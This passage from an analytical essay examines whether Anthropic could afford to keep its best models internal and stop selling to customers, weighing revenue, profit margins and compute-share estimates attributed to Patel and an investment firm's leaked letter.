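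A drug company might pay $50,000 for a promising molecule, but nobody would pay $11,200 to have an agent repair a checkout page, and customers use agents largely for small jobs like that. Anthropic would have to sell 33,600 results at $50,000 each in three months to replace even a tenth of its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. If each result took 50 hours, that would occupy about 3,500 experts full time. An automated narrow product needs far fewer staff, but it once again lets customers send requests to the model, so the developer needs filters.

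In a leaked letter quoted by Patel, the investment firm Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from under a tenth in the first half of the year. The firm also estimates that training, experiments and this internal use together take up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing. If that is right, customers use less than 30% of the computing and pay for most of the rest, so a company that stopped serving them would free only that share of its chips and lose nearly all its income.

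Patel draws a different conclusion from the same figures. He thinks companies expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of today's AI, so they will eventually stop needing customers. That could happen if investors were willing to pay for years of research without sales. For now, Anthropic still needs its customers. Its operating profit in the second quarter was about 8% of revenue, so losing a twelfth of its sales without cutting costs would have eliminated the profit. Its cash could cover a loss like that for a long time, but it signed its chip contracts on the assumption that sales would keep growing.

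Anthropic can therefore afford to keep its best model in-house for some months while it sells the previous one, as it did with Mythos Preview. It could afford to keep every future model in-house only if its rivals did the same, or if the models' results became so valuable that a few large customers could replace the revenue from millions of small ones.
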